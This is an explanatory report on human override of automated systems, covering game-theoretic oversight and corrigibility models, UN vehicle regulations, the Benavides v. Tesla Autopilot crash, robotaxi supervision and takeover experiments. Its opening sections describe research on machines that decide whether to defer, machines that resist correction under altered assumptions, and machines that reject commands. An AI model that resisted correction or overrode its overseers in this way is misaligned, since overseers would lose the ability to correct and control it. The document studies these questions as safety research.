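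Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three versions of the operating system. When the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is always to ask. When the person knows the full number, the best policy is to ask about only one type of code, because the person can then infer the type from the request and use their extra knowledge. More information never lowers the best achievable result, so better displays are still worth having, but they don't guarantee more human control.

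A request is informative only if the person knows how to interpret it. In Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The grasp is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing. The operator estimates a 30 per cent chance of a failing bracket, so the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would let the robot proceed.

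The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing. Asking the operator reduces the payoff by 100. If she treats requests as routine, she will still value the grasp at +49 and approve it, so the robot gains nothing by asking and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer from the request that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. Takeover requests in cars plausibly depend on the same understanding, because drivers learn to ignore an alert that also sounds for trivial reasons.

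Tong's operator can intervene only if the robot asks, a rule taken from Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025). They adopted it because people cannot watch every decision in real time. In their game, the machine repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. They prove that if designers set the rewards and penalties so that the machine's and the person's incentives are suitably aligned, a machine that gains from acting alone more often cannot make the person worse off by doing so.

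They also ran a simulation in which one program had to cross a grid containing lava while a second program oversaw it. The overseer could identify moves that avoided lava but had no information about the first program's destination. The first program learned to ask for oversight near the lava, and the second learned to provide it there and otherwise not to interrupt. The first program reached its goal without entering the lava. This suggests that an overseer can be useful without being able to do the whole task, although no people took part in the simulation.

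### Obedience that does not depend on the machine's estimates

In all these models, a machine that decides whether to defer relies on its own estimates of the stakes and of the person's reliability. If a car's radar mistakes a sign gantry on the motorway for a stopped vehicle, the driver needs to override the car, but the same error will lead the software to calculate that the override is a serious mistake.

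The result from the off-switch game holds only if the system's whole account of what people value, and of its own uncertainty, is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) notes that the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and that people need to be able to redirect it despite them. Carey therefore argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified.

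*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal that outranks the task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. Preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth and limiting side effects also outrank the task. In the numerical example, such a robot would wait even for a person who errs 45 per cent of the time. It would lose 0.5 on average by waiting, but that loss may be worth accepting to protect against a robot that has misjudged the person or the action.

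A machine can object to a command before obeying it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) considers machines that deliberately reject some commands, and proposes a chain of command through which the user can override the objection. A car might resist the accelerator at first, then accelerate if the driver presses harder. This would catch some slips while letting the driver keep the decision right, but it takes time that the driver may not have in an emergency.

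### Delay, fatigue and the right to be wrong

In most of these models, the person can take as long as they need. In Banik and Hovakimyan's simulations, a successful override takes effect within a tenth of a second, and in the off-switch game nothing happens while the person thinks. Experiments on takeover times show that real drivers take longer, and the benefit of an override can disappear while they do. Suppose D starts at 10 and falls by 2 for every second the driver spends working out what is happening. With h at 3 and p at 0.8, an immediate override saves 5, but one made after four seconds loses 1.4.

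Waiting can also make a machine less likely to defer. If the delay lowers the payoff by c, deferring in the off-switch example is worth 6 − 10e − c, so even a perfect judge isn't worth waiting for once c exceeds 4. Freedman and Gleave show in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that small changes to three assumptions behind the off-switch result can produce machines that resist correction. The assumptions are that human feedback is free, that the person is rational, and that the person and the machine play the game only once.

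The models also leave out fatigue. Banik and Hovakimyan let p vary over time, but on a preset schedule that does not depend on how long the person has been watching. Overman and Bayati penalize requests, but their overseer never gets worse at judging them. An operator who errs 10 per cent of the time in the morning might err 45 per cent of the time after hundreds of requests. In the off-switch example, the value of deferring would then fall from 5 to 1.5. A machine that evaluates each request separately will not account for the harm its requests do to the operator's later judgement.

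Finally, in these models a right to stop the machine has value only through the results of using it. The wheelchair user may want to decide how close to sit to a table even if she sometimes bumps into it. The off-switch calculation could include a value v for leaving the decision to the person. If e is 0.45 and v is 1, deferring is worth 2.5 and again beats acting, which is worth 2. But a large enough benefit from acting would still outweigh v, whereas a right to decide normally includes some freedom to decide badly. For example, a patient can refuse a treatment that would help, and doctors cannot override the refusal by showing that the benefits are large.

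Garber and colleagues accept that the payoff in such games may not represent everything a person cares about, so a machine can maximise it and still act against the person's wishes. The weight that the right to be wrong deserves also depends on who bears the risk. The wheelchair user mostly risks injuring her own knees, but a driver who wrongly cancels an emergency stop also endangers whoever is in the stopped vehicle ahead.

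## How emergency override is built into road vehicles

A driver who wants to override a car's system can only push, pull or press something, and the software must infer what the driver wants from that movement. Engineers decide in advance which movements count as an override, how much force they require and what the system does afterwards. UN regulations settle many of these choices in Europe and Japan but do not apply in the United States, where manufacturers mostly choose for themselves and a jury may judge the choice after a crash.

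### An override step by step

Suppose an assistance system is steering a car along a country road at 90 kilometres an hour while the driver's hands rest on the wheel. A ladder lies across half the lane, and the system has not recognised it. The driver steers round it, which sets off the following steps:

1. The driver pulls the wheel to the left, against the electric motor that is holding the car in its lane.
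2. A sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver is twisting the wheel. If the driver used a pedal instead, other sensors would measure its position or the brake pressure.
3. The software tests whether the movement looks deliberate. It compares the force with a threshold, and may also require the force to last for a certain time.
4. If the movement passes the test, the software reduces its own steering. It usually does so gradually, because a driver who is pushing against a motor may swerve too far if the motor suddenly lets go.
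5. A symbol on the dashboard changes, sometimes with a sound, to show what the system is still doing.
6. Once the driver eases off, the system resumes steering, waits for the driver to reactivate it, or stays off.

The car travels 2.5 metres in each tenth of a second, so it covers 12.5 metres of the distance to the ladder during a half-second test of intent.

A driver can override a system without switching it off. Level 2 systems come under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation distinguishes an active system from one that is on stand-by or off, and it allows the system to stay active during an override as long as the driver's input has priority. A driver who has just steered round a ladder in the road may therefore see no change in the dashboard symbol.

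### Wheel, brake, accelerator and switch

Regulation 171 defines an override as a temporary intervention through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. Its rules differ between these controls, and it covers switching the system off separately.

| What the driver does | What the driver takes over | What the system does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed | Resumes only after a separate action by the driver |
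| Presses the accelerator for more acceleration than the system is producing | Speed | Resumes speed control by itself, up to the current maximum speed |
| Turns the wheel | Steering | May remain active and resume, as the manufacturer decides |
| Switches the system off | Steering and speed | Stays off until the driver deliberately switches it on |

Treating the two pedals differently makes sense if drivers usually press them for different reasons. Drivers who brake have often seen something the system missed, and a car that sped up again as soon as they lifted their foot could hit it. Drivers who accelerate often just want to go faster briefly, for example to pass a lorry, and would find it tedious to reactivate the system each time.

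A driver may also press the accelerator because they think the car is braking for no reason, as on the motorway. Under Regulation 171, this would override the assistance system's braking, but not necessarily automatic emergency braking, which is a separate system. Pressing the accelerator by mistake also does more harm than any other mistaken input, because it increases the car's speed.

A driver who turns the steering wheel rejects the car's plan and begins an alternative, whereas a driver who presses an off switch only rejects the plan. The switch is unambiguous, since people seldom press it by accident, but the driver has to find it first. Under Regulation 171, once the driver switches the system off, the car may not automatically move to another system that provides continuous steering or speed control, such as ordinary cruise control.

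Drivers may also want to override a minimal-risk manoeuvre. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes a German classification under which they can do so by braking, accelerating, steering or using an on/off switch. Across four studies, Karakaya found that drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, and that this mismatch was the main reason they intervened. Many drivers therefore override because they want to stop in a different place or in a different way, and they cannot indicate that preference with an off switch.

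### How hard a push should count

Any test of intent can fail in two ways. If a light touch is enough, the driver may accidentally cancel the steering and not realise that the car has stopped following the lane. If the test requires a heavy pull, some drivers will be unable to override the car when they need to, and others will do so too late.

The table compares three possible settings for the steering wheel, using illustrative figures. Force is in newtons (N), and ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag.

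| What happens at the wheel | Threshold of 10 N, no minimum time | Threshold of 45 N for half a second | 20 N for 0.4 seconds, or 40 N at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elbow knocks it with 15 N for 0.2 seconds | Accidental override | No effect | No effect |
| A driver with weak hands pulls steadily with 30 N | Immediate override | No override | Override after 0.4 seconds |
| A driver swerves with 60 N | Immediate override | Override after half a second | Immediate override |

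The rule that combines force and duration does best because it accepts strong steering movements immediately and weaker ones only if they last. It still fails if a driver turns round to a child in the back seat and drags the wheel with 45 N of force. Force and duration alone can't distinguish that movement from an emergency swerve, so designers may also use a camera to check where the driver is looking.

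Regulation 171 caps the steering force needed for an override at 50 N, which protects drivers from a wheel that is too stiff. Below that cap, manufacturers choose how light a touch counts as an override, and the regulation also lets them allow small corrections, such as steering round a pothole. The effect of pressing a pedal depends on what the system is already doing, so a light touch on the brake may have no effect if the car is already braking harder.

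Regulators first described override without numerical thresholds. UN Regulation 79, an older rule on steering equipment reproduced by Villanyautosok (2019), provides that the driver can always override steering assistance "by deliberate action". A draft amendment on automated steering would have required systems to suppress "excessive intervention", also without a figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016), the international carmakers' association OICA proposed objective thresholds instead. A numerical threshold is easier to test, but a single threshold suits some drivers better than others because arm strength varies.

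Some cars add to the difficulty by also using the steering sensor to check that the driver is holding the wheel. The driver then has to pull hard enough for the sensor to detect a hand, but not so hard that the software treats the pull as an override.

Drivers who dislike a system's interventions can switch it off instead of overriding it each time. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2025) analysed almost 13,500 survey responses, with Germany, Austria, Denmark and Switzerland strongly represented. In the survey, 30.7 per cent of drivers actively switched off lane-keeping assistance, compared with 12.8 per cent for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Drivers complained about the lane-keeping system's precision as well as its interventions, so an easier override would probably not persuade all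 of them to leave it on. Drivers who switch it off also lose its help when an intervention would have been right.

### Taking back only part of the driving

In a partial override, the driver takes over either steering or speed control and leaves the other to the system. For example, a driver joining a motorway can press the accelerator to match the traffic while the system keeps the car in its lane. When a system temporarily provides only steering or only speed control, Regulation 171 treats it as having dropped from level 2 to level 1.

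There is a good safety reason for allowing steering assistance to continue when the driver brakes. If a driver braked for a deer with both hands off the wheel and the brake pedal also cancelled the steering assistance, nobody would be steering. The regulation gives a similar example and suggests that the system should not stop steering while it detects that the driver's hands are off the wheel.

The arrangement also makes it harder for drivers to know what they have taken over. Because the car keeps following the lane smoothly, the whole system seems to be working, even when the speed control has stopped braking for obstacles. Drivers don't find out about the braking until something is in the way.

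### Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida involved this combination. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is Tesla's level 2 system, which combines steering with cruise control. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

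The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of the controls and separates agreed facts from disputed ones. The cruise control limited itself to 45 miles an hour on the road where McGee was driving, but he pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62. He never pressed the pedal by more than 20 per cent, and the car continued to steer itself. Both sides agreed that Autopilot remained engaged at that pedal level.

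The pedal overrode the cruise control's braking. After six seconds of such an override, the car was designed to display an alert that the cruise control would not brake. McGee received this alert about 66 seconds before the crash. The next warning was another visual alert when Autopilot shut itself down 1.65 seconds before impact, while McGee was looking for his phone. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers about 46 metres in that time.

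The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking. The emergency brake and the collision warning could both work at up to 90 miles an hour, but neither activated, even though the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. An expert for the plaintiffs acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have activated. The order therefore establishes that McGee cancelled one kind of braking by pressing the accelerator, but leaves open why the emergency brake did not activate.

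McGee accepted that it was his job to watch for the stop sign. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often got round the lockout by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive.

Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported that the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible on 1 August 2025. The jury assigned the other 67 per cent to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200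 million in punitive damages. The verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking that court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

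The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car, which is hard to reconcile with the agreed fact that the car kept steering. Its argument about what buyers expect is stronger. The plaintiffs had faulted the car for lacking a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not standard in 2019, and that ordinary drivers would not expect a car to retake control from someone who is accelerating. More automatic braking could also make cars stop for hazards that aren't there.

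McGee was both commanding more speed and relying on a machine that he thought would stop for a parked car. He could do both at once because pressing the pedal cancelled the braking but left the steering on, and one message on a screen did not correct his mistake. We cannot tell from the verdict which warning or design would have prevented the crash, since McGee might have dropped his phone in any car.

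The driver's command was much clearer in a later Texas crash, in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), on what appears to be the same crash, calls full accelerator input "active human control" and contrasts it with the overreliance in Benavides. The contrast is fair with respect to control, but it leaves open whether a car that detects the end of the road should cut its power, a question the article treats as secondary.

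### What the treaties and UN rules require

For decades, the main international treaty on road traffic, the Vienna Convention of 1968, required every moving vehicle to have a driver who could control it at all times. An amendment in force since March 2016 accepts automated systems that meet international technical rules for vehicles. It accepts other automated systems only if the driver can override them or switch them off.

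A further amendment, Article 34 *bis*, took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied when a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on how such vehicles operate. The exemption applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle meets. A country can now permit a vehicle with nobody on board able to override it, so national law has to supply the protection that an override used to provide.

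UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system that drives on motorways and similar roads. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, and later amendments raised the limit to 130. According to the introduction to the amended text, as reproduced by the industry data service MarkLines, the driver can always override the system.

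The detailed clauses of Regulation 157 give the driver a narrower right to override than its introduction describes. To override the system, a steering input must exceed a threshold that combines force and duration, and the threshold must vary with signs that the driver is paying attention. A deliberate press on either pedal triggers a takeover request, so that a driver who has been reading does not end up responsible for the speed while assuming that the car is handling everything else. The system may also weaken or suppress an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision.

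The legal effect of approval depends on each country's law. In Great Britain, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a vehicle approved under Regulation 157 for use in the United Kingdom should normally qualify as self-driving, though officials decide each case separately.

Regulation 171 assumes that the driver never stops being in charge. The assistance system must let the driver override it safely or switch it off at any time, and must allow for the driver's reaction time. It must also monitor whether the driver is ready to intervene. At speeds above 10 kilometres an hour, the system must prompt a driver who has looked away for five seconds to look back. It must escalate the request within another three seconds and, if the driver still doesn't respond, begin to bring the car to a safe stop no more than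 ten seconds after that. Up to 18 seconds can therefore pass before the car begins to stop, and at 100 kilometres an hour it travels 500 metres in that time.

The rules would also have made McGee's workaround harder. If the driver repeatedly fails to respond, the system must stay unavailable until the driver next starts the car.

### Manoeuvres that the car starts by itself

Regulation 171 sorts manoeuvres, such as lane changes, by who begins them. The driver commands a driver-initiated manoeuvre. The system proposes a driver-confirmed manoeuvre and carries it out only if the driver agrees. The system gives notice of a system-initiated manoeuvre and then carries it out unless the driver stops it. Driver confirmation corresponds to approval on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and system initiation corresponds to a veto.

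The original 2024 text of UN Regulation No. 171 only outlined the conditions for system-initiated manoeuvres and left several specific requirements blank. A first set of amendments filled some of the gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a record on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the amendments enable such manoeuvres and let systems omit some requests to hold the wheel. The record's summary mentions no change to the override rules. The amended version, published in Spanish as UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), took effect on 26 September 2025.

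To prevent misinterpretation, governments also adopted a supplement that removes references to system-initiated manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The supplement presumably applies to the original version of the regulation, which remains in use alongside the amended one. A manufacturer's options therefore depend on which version it seeks approval under.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation in Brussels, objected before the first amendments passed. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, Mütze (2024) argues that drivers should not remain responsible for lane changes they neither made nor requested. Mütze accepts brief emergency manoeuvres, such as steering the car to the hard shoulder when the driver is unconscious, but objects to routine manoeuvres for comfort in a level 2 car when level 3 systems that take over the responsibility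 already exist.

Drivers stay alert when an assistance system fails often, but as it improves, they rely on it more and watch it less. Mütze cites research in which drivers experienced with assistance systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted when the systems were on. Cameras can check where drivers are looking, but not whether they are paying attention to the road.

A driver's power to veto a manoeuvre can be weak in practice. Under the 2024 text, the system should give at least three seconds' notice where possible, and it may not start a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged. But a driver who has looked away can count as engaged again after looking back for as little as a fifth of a second, if the manufacturer judges that sufficient for the situation. A driver could therefore miss most of the notice and look up to find the manoeuvre already under way. The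 driver still has authority over the manoeuvre and full responsibility for it, but may not be able to judge it in time.

Defenders can reply that the regulation requires manufacturers to keep every manoeuvre controllable, and that a car may check its blind spot more reliably than a tired driver. That reply needs evidence from real traffic, which governments have been asking for. When the UN working party on automated vehicles met in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules before extending them, and Norway's asked a similar question. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records the answer that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety faults.

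Norway also warned that the next amendments could bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. The working party adopted them anyway and sent them to a vote in June 2026. Separate UN rules for automated driving systems in general were due for a vote at the same session. These would require manufacturers to make a documented case that the vehicle is safe. The working party considered changing eleven existing regulations, including 157 and 171, to fit the new rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries normally have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new rule, so neither the amendments nor the separate rules could take effect before the last days of 2026.

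### Vehicles with nobody at the wheel

A robotaxi passenger may have no pedals, no driving licence and no view of the road ahead. Level 4 systems don't have to let anyone on board take over, and their designers may prevent it to reduce the risk of a crash. The passenger usually keeps only the right to end the journey. In a Waymo robotaxi, for example, passengers can press a button on a screen or in the app to make the car look for a suitable place to pull over.

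Letting the car choose where to stop makes sense on a bridge or a level crossing, where stopping immediately could be worse than driving another 200 metres. It works less well if the passenger has smelled smoke. A designer could provide one control for "let me out soon" and another for "stop now", but the second would need protection against small children and pranks, which again raises the problem of where to set the threshold for triggering it.

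Remote staff can help with decisions that passengers cannot make, either by advising the vehicle or by driving it. Who holds the decision right depends on which they do. Waymo's remote staff mostly advise. When a car's software cannot confidently choose a way past a blocked lane, it sends them a question with camera images, and they can answer it or suggest a path. The software continues to drive and may reject the suggestion. In remote driving, a person at a control station operates the steering and brakes over a radio link. Germany has allowed this on public roads since December 2025, under a trial ordinance that treats the remote operator as the driver.

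German law provides a third arrangement for vehicles that drive themselves. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it has to stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the data the supervisor needs to assess it. The supervisor then decides whether the vehicle may proceed.

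The supervisor can always stop the vehicle, but the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. This check is useful because the supervisor sees the scene through cameras and may miss a cyclist beside the vehicle.

A remote override also depends on the connection. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels almost three metres during a 0.2-second delay in receiving a command. If the connection breaks, a remotely driven vehicle immediately loses its driver and needs an automatic way to stop. A vehicle that only takes remote advice could carry on until it next needed some, but German law requires it to reach a safe stop if the link to its supervisor breaks. This stricter rule makes sense if the purpose of supervision is to ensure that somebody can always switch the vehicle off.

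Safe stops can still cause trouble when many vehicles make them at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company reported that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars asked remote staff for confirmation first. Although staff were available and the connection worked, each person could answer only one car at a time, so the surge of requests delayed the replies. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

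## How override and takeover are tested

Even if a regulation requires that drivers be able to override a car, only tests with people can show whether they do so in time and whether it helps. Most of these tests cover takeovers in level 3 cars, where the driver may be reading when the car prompts them to resume driving. Fewer cover drivers who intervene without a prompt or who fail to intervene when they should.

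### What researchers measure

Suppose a car sounds a takeover request as it nears roadworks. The driver puts down a phone, takes the wheel, looks at the road, brakes and changes lane. Researchers can time each step and judge how well the driver carried it out.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first input | How soon the driver deliberately steers or brakes | Whether it was the right thing to do |
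| Time to stable control | How soon steering, speed and attention settle | How close the car came to a crash in the meantime |
| Quality of the manoeuvre | How hard the driver braked or steered, and how near the car came to a collision | Whether the driver understood the situation or was lucky |
| Needless interventions | How many drivers override a car that is acting correctly | Whether the override did any harm |
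| Missed interventions | How many drivers leave a mistaken car alone | Whether they failed to see the danger or trusted the car to avoid it |

An international standard defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the start of manual driving. Researchers disagree about when manual driving starts, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). Some researchers use the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others use the first conscious input, which they commonly detect when the wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. Liang and colleagues prefer the first conscious input, because drivers get their hands back on the wheel about as fast in hard situations as in easy ones. That movement is probably close to a reflex, so its timing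 is a poor indicator of how well the driver is coping.

Drivers take much longer to regain stable control, and there is no agreed point at which they have regained it. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal driving.

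A common measure of takeover quality is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car 30 metres from a stationary lorry and travelling at 15 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers usually report the smallest value during the manoeuvre. A driver can keep this value high by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out, with no accepted standard among them, and warn that this can lead researchers to opposite conclusions.

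### Why a quick takeover can be a bad one

*Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) compared pressing a pedal, pressing a button and turning the wheel as ways for a driver to take over. Thirty drivers aged 23 to 38 each tried all three controls in a simulator in Norway while joining and leaving a motorway. On the last run, the car was rounding a bend at 110 kilometres an hour when it signalled the driver to take over, five seconds before it would reach two crashed vehicles. In this emergency, a third of the drivers had the pedal, a third had the button and a third had the wheel.

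| Control | Average takeover time | Average smallest time to collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.04 s | 3.07 s | 0 |
| Steering wheel | 2.00 s | 1.81 s | 1 |
| Button | 2.49 s | 1.35 s | 3 |

Only one of the thirty drivers took more than five seconds to take over, but four crashed, so at least three took control within the time budget and still hit the vehicles.

Part of the explanation is that the researchers counted the five seconds up to the point where the car would reach the wreck, and a driver who means to stop has to be in control well before that. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 153 metres in five seconds. It needs about 58 metres to stop if the driver brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. A driver who relied on the brakes alone therefore had about three seconds to take over.

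Timing also stopped at different points in the drivers' response. A driver who pressed the brake was already slowing down, but one who pressed the button had only switched off the automation and still had to brake or steer. Karimi and colleagues add that drivers are less used to taking control with a button and may need longer to find it under stress. Yet the button had been the quickest control at ordinary motorway exits, averaging 1.55 seconds, so testing only routine takeovers would have made it look like a good choice.

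With about ten drivers per control, the collision counts are only a rough guide. The researchers had also told participants to wait for the request before taking over. Participants had nothing to read or hold, so distracted drivers might well do worse.

Liang's (2026) Delft doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, gives another reason to separate speed from quality. Liang tested 57 drivers in a simulator to see which of their characteristics best predicted each measure. Awareness of the surroundings mainly predicted how soon drivers pressed the takeover button and looked at the road. Spare capacity, the margin between what a driver can do and what the task demands, was the better predictor of how hard they braked and how risky the takeover felt. Liang measured spare capacity partly through drivers' own ratings, and a driver who has just had a fright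 may give a low one. Even so, a driver can evidently press the button quickly without being ready to handle the driving that follows.

### Needless and missed interventions

When a car issues a takeover request, the driver knows that somebody has to act. Without a request, the driver has to decide whether the car is making a mistake, and may step in unnecessarily or fail to step in when needed.

In Britten and Hankey's test-track experiment, two of the 34 drivers on video intervened while the car was avoiding a cardboard box. Neither needed to, because the car was already braking or swerving correctly, at about 3 metres per second squared. That is 6 per cent of drivers, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 20 per cent.

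*Do you trust me?* (2023), the journal version of the experiment, reports that the two drivers pressed the brake 2.3 and 3.0 seconds after the manoeuvre began. One then steered round the box into the next lane, and the other let the car finish its swerve before steering. Both interventions were safe, but one driver per manoeuvre is too few to show how such interventions usually turn out. The manoeuvre starts 78 metres before the box in the journal version and 60 metres before it in the original report. The longer distance fits the stated braking rate better, since a car braking at that rate from 20 metres per second needs about 67 metres to stop.

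Drivers in simulators have intervened far more often. *Do you trust me?* cites an experiment by Becker and colleagues (2022) in which the car braked sharply for a vehicle that cut in. Between 15.7 and 25.5 per cent of drivers took over, and some of them crashed as a result. In another experiment, by Karakaya and Bengler (2021), more than half intervened during minimal-risk manoeuvres. But Britten and Hankey's car had plenty of room, while Becker's began braking when it was less than a third of a second behind the other vehicle. A minimal-risk manoeuvre also interrupts or ends the journey, and drivers often have their own preferences about where to stop.

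Roche and colleagues ran two simulator experiments in which they required drivers to intervene. When the car was already braking hard (2020), drivers tended to brake too strongly or change lanes unnecessarily. When it was making an emergency lane change (2022), they tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit the obstacle. Requiring drivers to intervene gives researchers plenty of interventions to study, but some of those drivers would otherwise have left the car alone. The results are therefore evidence of how badly an override can go, but not of how often drivers would attempt one.

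Missed interventions are mainly a problem at level 2, where the driver has to catch the car's mistakes. Victor and colleagues (2018) and Pipkorn and colleagues (2021) tested drivers with an object in the lane that the car would not avoid. In its summary of the results, *Do you trust me?* says that some drivers hit the object with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. In Pipkorn's study, 76 drivers spent half an hour on a test track with automation that worked very well before the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a rubbish bag or a stationary car. Those who crashed generally reacted later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to braking, though a camera and a steering sensor would have classed many of them as attentive.

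Like most of Britten and Hankey's participants, the drivers who crashed watched the hazard and left the car to deal with it. That was the right decision on Britten and Hankey's track, but it caused a collision on the other. A test that counts only one kind of error can therefore make a system look better than it is. If a carmaker stiffened the steering so that fewer people interrupted a correct swerve, more people might fail to override a wrong one. Some cars will offer both level 2 and level 3, and a driver who has seen such a car avoid obstacles at level 3 may wait for it to do so at level 2. *Do you trust me?* recommends testing for this.

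A warning helps when the driver hasn't noticed the problem. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a simulator study of 72 people in which the probability of a collision was 6 per cent with timely warnings and up to 52 per cent without them. The 52 per cent figure is the worst result among the unwarned drivers. Heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit of the warnings.

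### Simulators, hidden drivers, tracks and roads

Most of the evidence comes from simulators. Karimi and colleagues could send thirty people towards the same simulated wreck at the same speed without endangering anyone, which no other method allows. But participants know that they cannot be hurt, and programmed traffic is less varied than real traffic. Eriksson and colleagues (2017) found that drivers responded to takeover requests faster in real traffic than in a simulator. Response times measured in simulators may therefore be too long in some situations, although a driver who has relaxed over months of owning the car could respond more slowly than any laboratory volunteer.

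In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a person secretly drives the car while participants believe that software is driving. This lets researchers study level 3 driving on real roads without a level 3 car. Few such cars are available, and some manufacturers have recently paused theirs. But the human driver can't repeat a manoeuvre as exactly as a machine would, and can't safely stage a real emergency. The deception may also be weak, as it was in Britten and Hankey's study, where participants knew that the person behind them could take control.

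On a test track, a real car can head toward a soft obstacle. Participants feel the car brake, and researchers can see whether people swerve when they are physically in the car. Each person can be surprised only once, so 36 participants provide at most 36 events. An empty track also lacks other traffic, such as a van following closely.

Road data come from ordinary journeys or manufacturers' trials. Unlike staged events, they can show how often drivers take over and why. But they include few emergencies, and researchers seldom know what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened, so they can't easily tell needless interventions from necessary ones.

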